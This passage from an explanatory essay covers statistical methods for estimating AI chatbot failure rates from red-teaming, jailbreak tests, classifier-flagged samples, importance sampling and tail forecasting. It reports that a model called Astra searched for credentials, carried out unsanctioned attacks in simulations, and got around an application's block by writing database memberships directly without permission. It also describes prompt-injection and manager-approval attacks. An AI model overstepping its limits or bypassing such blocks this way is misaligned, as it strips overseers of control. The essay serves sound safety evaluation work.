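The second condition fails when the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose the true attack success rate is 50 percent for two models and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. On the first model, the judge catches 76 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failed ones. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. The measured success rates are then 46 and 60 percent, so the second model looks worse only because of the judge's errors. The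 requests can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests one study used to test for banned political activity clearly broke the rules.

Comparisons between an old and a new model also favor the new one when the attacks were designed to beat the old one. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training, and the programs that wrote them had instructions to defeat earlier GPT models. Suppose two models each fail on 10 percent of all possible attacks, and their failures are independent. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on about 10 percent, although the two are equally vulnerable.

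Even a fair comparison ranks models only on the attacks in the test. Chatbots A, B and C would tie in such a comparison. For Astra, the evidence is mixed. It ranked as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's targeted tests and received fewer serious flags in the replayed coding tasks (34 against 73). But in those tasks it searched for credentials, such as passwords, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's earlier forecasting study, prompts selected for making older models fail poorly predicted how failure rates would change in real use.

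Attack success rates are useful for comparing models when the attacks, the number of tries and the judge's accuracy are the same for each model. A developer can then tell customers worried about those attacks which model resists them better.

### Whether a red-team rate is a safe ceiling

A system can fail more often in ordinary use than when a red team attacks it, even though the red team is trying to make it fail and ordinary customers aren't. Attacks on chatbot C succeed 8 percent of the time, but its failure rate in ordinary use is 12 percent. It might, for instance, misread a common question about expired gift cards, which a red team focused on attacks with invented managers would never ask.

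This can happen because red teams look for the failures they can imagine, and developers train models to resist the same ones. An openly suspicious request may also make a model more cautious than a routine one would. In one test, OpenAI checked whether Astra would try to get around a second model's refusal to allow a command, and it never did. But in the replayed coding tasks, when an application blocked Astra from adding test users, Astra created their memberships directly in the database without asking for permission.

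The two results are consistent. If Astra gets around restrictions in fewer than one task in a thousand, a test of a few hundred runs will often find no cases. Anyone who had concluded from the zero that Astra never does this would have been wrong.

The red team's failure rate is an upper bound on the rate in ordinary use only if ordinary conversations fail less often than the attacks. That is plausible for some failures, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, which few customers would get by accident. For failures in general, the tester would have to check by sampling ordinary conversations, and that sample would give the ordinary rate directly.

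### Real attackers search too

Real attackers also choose whatever seems most likely to work. For a system that people will attack, a targeted search is therefore a more realistic test than a random sample of ordinary conversations, which may contain no attacks. This is a good reason to use red teams, but their results still don't give a failure rate.

The failure rate from attacks is the share of conversations that are attacks multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed. At best, a red team can estimate the second number. If 8 percent of attacks succeed, a million conversations will contain 80 successful attacks when one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and 8,000 when one in ten is.

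The 8 percent is right only if the red team also matches real attackers in skill and persistence. OpenAI therefore reports some results by the number of tries, although real attackers can keep going past the number tested. On 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 tries was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

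Real attackers also learn from one another. If one publishes a prompt that works, thousands can copy it, and the share of attacks that succeed may rise suddenly even though the model hasn't changed. An owner who wants to prepare for this can ask a red team how many hours it took to find the first successful attack and how much damage that attack could do. The red team can answer both questions from its own records without knowing how often attacks occur.

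## When selective testing can still produce a rate

A red team's results give no failure rate because nobody knows how likely the team was to try any particular prompt. A tester can heavily favour suspicious items and still estimate the rate, as long as the tester selects items by random draws that give every item a known chance above zero.

### Counting each failure by its chance of selection

For each failure in the sample, the tester divides 1 by its inclusion probability, then adds up the results:

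estimated failures in the population = sum of 1/π over the failures in the sample

Here π is the inclusion probability, so a bad conversation with a 1 in 50 chance of entering the sample counts as 50. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works because, over many repeated samples, that conversation would add 50 in one sample out of 50 and nothing in the others, which averages to exactly 1. The same holds for every failure that has some chance of selection. A failure with no chance of selection never enters a sample, so no weight can correct for its absence. If the chance of selection is unknown, the tester can't calculate the weight.

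For amounts, the size of the error replaces the 1. In the PCAOB's example, every item had a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, so $3,000 of errors became $60,000. The chances can differ between items, because for statistical sampling IAASA's edition of ISA 530 requires only that they be known. It also allows the auditor to sample monetary units instead of invoices, which gives large invoices a higher chance of being selected.

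Suppose an auditor starts at a random point in a €1 million account and picks every 10,000th euro, then examines the invoice that each euro belongs to. An invoice's chance of selection is its recorded value divided by €10,000, up to a maximum of 100 percent:

| Recorded value | Correct value | Chance of selection | Weight | Projected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €19,500 | 100% | 1 | €500 too high |
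| €2,000 | €1,500 | 20% | 5 | €2,500 too high |
| €500 | €0 | 5% | 20 | €10,000 too high |
| €100 | €5,000 | 1% | 100 | €490,000 too low |

The €20,000 invoice is certain to enter the sample, so its error, like any error in items the auditor examines in full, needs no projection. The method does worst in the last row, where the auditor misses the €100 invoice in 99 samples out of 100, and in the other one the projection is almost half the account. The estimates are correct on average, but no single one is useful. Sampling by value is therefore a poor way to look for amounts that are too low.

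### A classifier that flags one conversation in a hundred

Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of a chatbot's 1,000,000 conversations as suspicious. A tester draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged conversations at random and finds 20 failures among the flagged ones and none among the others.

| | Conversations | Sampled | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
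| Flagged | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | about 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 200 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 14,850 |

The estimate is 1,000 failures, or 0.1 percent of the log. A tester who ignored the weights would divide 20 by 400 and report 5 percent, which is 50 times too high.

The upper bound depends almost entirely on the unflagged conversations. With no failures among the 200 reviewed, that part could still have a failure rate of 1.5 percent, which would make up about 1.5 percent of the whole log. The chatbot therefore can't be shown to meet a limit of 1 percent, although the best estimate is 0.1 percent. Reviewing another 800 unflagged conversations and finding no failures would lower the bound for that part to 0.3 percent, while reviewing another 800 flagged ones would hardly change the overall bound.

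The usual margin of error doesn't show this, because it is zero for a group with no failures in its sample. The formula therefore treats the failure rate of the unflagged conversations as known exactly and gives a range of 0.06 to 0.14 percent. One failure among the unflagged conversations sampled would have counted as 4,950 failures and raised the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

If the tester only needs to know whether the chatbot meets its limit, it would be better to draw all 400 conversations from the full log. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, such a sample would have a 67 percent chance of containing no failures, and the upper bound would then be 0.75 percent. The split sample is better for showing what the failures look like, because it found 20 of them.

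A tester can't skip the unflagged sample by relying on the classifier's known accuracy, because measuring how many failures the classifier misses usually means reading unflagged conversations.

### Sampling from a distribution with more failures

Strata work when the tester has a list of items to draw from. When the tester generates the items, the equivalent method is importance sampling. The tester draws from a distribution in which failures are more common than in the population, then weights each result to correct for this. If p(x) is the probability of item x in the population and q(x) its probability in the test, the weight is p(x)/q(x). The sum of the failures' weights, divided by the number of items tested, estimates the population's failure rate.

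The earlier chatbot fails on 4 percent of gift card questions, which are 5 percent of what customers ask, and on 0.2 percent of the rest. A tester who simulates customers could have half of them ask about gift cards. Each gift card question then has a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and each other question a weight of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. In 1,000 conversations the tester can expect 20 failures on gift cards and one on something else. The weighted rate is (20 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9)/1,000, or 0.39 percent, which matches the rate in real use.

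The tester now has about 21 failures to study instead of four, but the estimate's variance is only about 2 percent lower than that of an ordinary random sample of 1,000. The gain is small because almost half of the real failures concern other subjects, which the test samples less. Importance sampling saves effort only if nearly all the failures are in the subjects the tester samples more.

A person who writes attack prompts can't say how likely they were to write each one, so the tester can't compute the weights. A language model can supply them because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can become a form of importance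 sampling if the tester can compute the weights.

### Estimating events rarer than one in 100,000

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, wanted to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling. They tested tiny language models with one, two or four layers on eight kinds of artificial input, such as strings of Spanish words in which each word was drawn independently. They estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. By running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, they found tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. In that many random runs, an event with a probability of one in a million has only about a 6 percent chance of appearing at least once.

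"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two kinds of method. Importance sampling uses the model's gradients to find input tokens that make the target output more likely, draws inputs containing more of them, and reweights the results to correct for the skewed sampling. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find an input that triggers the output. Its best version splits the model's internal state for each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across inputs, so 65,536 real runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

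Importance sampling was more accurate on average than extrapolation, though the best extrapolation method did much better than a simple baseline. Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when triggers are too hard to find. Their extreme example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

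Wu and Hilton's scores somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. The scoring rule can't handle an estimate of zero, and many estimates were zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester in practice wouldn't have the true probabilities. They repeated the comparison with a score that allows zeros, and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate them.

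Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer to the truth on average than the older extrapolation method, but its estimates were more scattered. Under a score that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better in the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied in the two-layer one. Under a score that penalized underestimates much more heavily, the extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor would have reason to prefer the second score.

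### From single tokens to whole answers

Wu and Hilton acknowledged that their setting was unrealistic, since a developer could filter out a single bad token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to complete answers. For a fixed question, they estimated how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. To get more harmful answers, they altered the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, then sampled from this unsafe version. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

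Testing each question only once can miss these failures. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful questions when it answered each one once, using its most likely words. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Importance sampling came close to the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers could be enough to estimate a probability of harm near one in 10,000.

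That agreement wasn't tested for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which 10,000 ordinary answers had produced no harmful one, so they could not check estimates far below one in 10,000. They estimated a probability of five in a trillion for the model Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a slightly reworded version of the question, the estimate was 0.15 percent. A tester who used only the first wording would have had a precise-looking figure for a question that customers may well ask differently.

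The method also needs the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reaches a rare failure in steps, using only prompts and answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates variants that are at least as severe, and repeats. The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares that pass each step. For example, if one prompt in ten passes each of five steps and 30 of the last 100 prompts reach the failure, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million. With 100 prompts in each group, that takes 600 prompts, while a random sample would need about 330,000 to expect one failure. The 600 prompts provide less information than 600 independent ones would, because variants resemble the prompts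 they came from.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for failures such as answers that run on far too long. They created their starting prompts by picking random points in another model's representation of words and converting them to the nearest tokens. Each prompt has a well-defined probability, but customers are unlikely to write such prompts. The researchers say their results do not estimate how often the failures occur in deployment.

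### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Another approach uses questions that haven't failed yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly Anthropic researchers, measure each question's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A set of 1,000 questions may produce no failures even though some have a 0.1 percent chance of failing and many have a far smaller chance. Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest among 100,000 questions.

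Jones and colleagues assume that the upper tail follows a regular pattern. They convert each question's elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). For high scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall along a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for many kinds of distribution. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

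In a simplified version with two points, suppose the riskiest 1 percent of questions start at a probability of 0.01 percent, and the riskiest 0.1 percent start at 0.1 percent. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies −log *p* by 0.75. The riskiest question in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2 percent. But the forecast is sensitive to the data. If the second probability had been 0.05 or 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the forecast for 100,000 questions would have been 0.6 or 5.9 percent, respectively.

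To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from up to 1,000 questions and compared the results with up to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 simulated ones for the chance of any failure. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of the top ten. The typical errors, as factors by which a forecast was too high or too low, were about as follows:

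| Forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of questions above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 questions | 20 | 330 |

The tail method is much better than the baseline but far from precise. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Of the forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. The forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34 percent of the time, so an auditor could treat one as a rough best estimate but not as an upper bound at 95 percent confidence.

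Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they included a key fact. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the extrapolation was shorter, to at most 10,000 questions.

Angell and colleagues combined the two methods by using importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities and then forecasting the worst question in a larger set. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions. Forecasts made from 30 percent of the 7,725 versions were accurate when checked against the rest. But if the split was by version, as their description suggests, almost every question in the check set also had versions in the forecasting set. The check set was only about twice as large as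 the forecasting set, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts for a log a thousand times larger.

### When a weighted estimate goes wrong

Importance sampling misses any failure that the test distribution never produces. If the tester asks only about gift cards, the weighted estimate for the chatbot is 0.2 percent, about half the true rate, and the results contain no sign of the error. Similarly, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues note in *Reachable Coverage* that an automatic software testing tool cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach. Angell and colleagues guard against this problem by mixing the unsafe model with the original one, so that any answer the original could give remains possible, but some answers may still be too unlikely to appear in a sample of practical size.

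Failures that the test can produce but rarely does raise the same problem as the €100 invoice. Suppose 500 test conversations include 31 failures. Thirty of them have a weight of 0.001, because the test made them much more common than they are in use, and one has a weight of 2. The estimated failure rate is 2.03/500, or 0.4 percent. Without the failure weighted 2, it would be 0.006 percent, nearly 70 times lower. By the usual measure of effective sample size, the 31 failures provide about as much information as one. Most samples would miss the failure weighted 2, so an estimator that is right on average can still be too low in almost every sample. Testers should therefore report the largest weights with the estimate.

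Some newer methods avoid large weights by changing the test less. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but periodically moves the sampling budget toward unfinished answers that look likely to go wrong.

Tail forecasts assume that the pattern in the tested questions also holds for untested ones. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, because generating millions of questions was too expensive. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, and they assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the real ones. Even if the distributions match, a failure with a sharp trigger could break the pattern. If a chatbot behaves badly only when a message contains a certain code word, questions without the word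 may have an elicitation probability near zero, and the ten riskiest of them would then give no evidence of the question that contains it.

### Searches that learn from what they find

Red teams and automated attack programs usually change course when something works, which makes their results harder to weight. The closest parallel is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (2018), by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, treats fuzzing as a search for species, with each test as a sample, so testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the estimate to a campaign that has found no vulnerabilities.

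This is possible because testers can count new parts of the program as well as new bugs. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* defines residual risk as the probability that the next test finds a new bug, which can't be higher than the probability that it finds anything new. If a million random tests reached 50 parts of the program exactly once each, the chance that the next test reaches a new part is about 50 in a million, and the residual risk is no higher.

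The estimate assumes that each test is independent of the others. Many fuzzers violate this because they keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variants of them. Suppose such a fuzzer makes ten variants of each of the 50 inputs, and every variant reaches the same part of the program as the original. Each of those parts has now been reached 11 times. Because none has been reached only once, the estimated chance of finding something new is zero, even though the variants gave no information about the parts that haven't been reached.

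*STADS* reports that the bias shrinks as a campaign goes on and discoveries slow down, but it may not disappear in practice. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), a later study found that existing approaches significantly underestimate the residual risk in such campaigns. Similarly, a red team that tries many variants of one successful trick may seem to have run out of new failures only because it has stopped looking for them.

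When ecologists find a rare animal in one plot, they also search the neighbouring plots. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that they correct the bias from this adaptive search with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. This works because they fix the rule for adding plots in advance, which lets them calculate inclusion probabilities. The paper proposes that software testers develop similar corrections, and points out that testers can measure the bias during a campaign by comparing predictions with what the fuzzer later finds.

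An AI tester can also change how it selects items during a test and still estimate a rate, if the test records the probability of every item drawn. One of Wu and Hilton's methods revises its input distribution after each batch. The weights stay correct because each batch is weighted by the distribution it was drawn from. Angell and colleagues choose the settings of their unsafe model on a tenth of the questions, then keep those settings fixed for the estimates.

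The retailer can do something similar with its red team's finding that the chatbot sometimes offers excluded refunds to customers who claim a manager has approved them. If a search of the log finds 1,000 conversations with this claim, the tester can draw 200 of them at random. If 16 of those fail, the tester would estimate 80 failures among the 1,000, because each conversation had a 1 in 5 chance of selection. The other 999,000 conversations need their own random sample, because chatbots A, B and C differ there.
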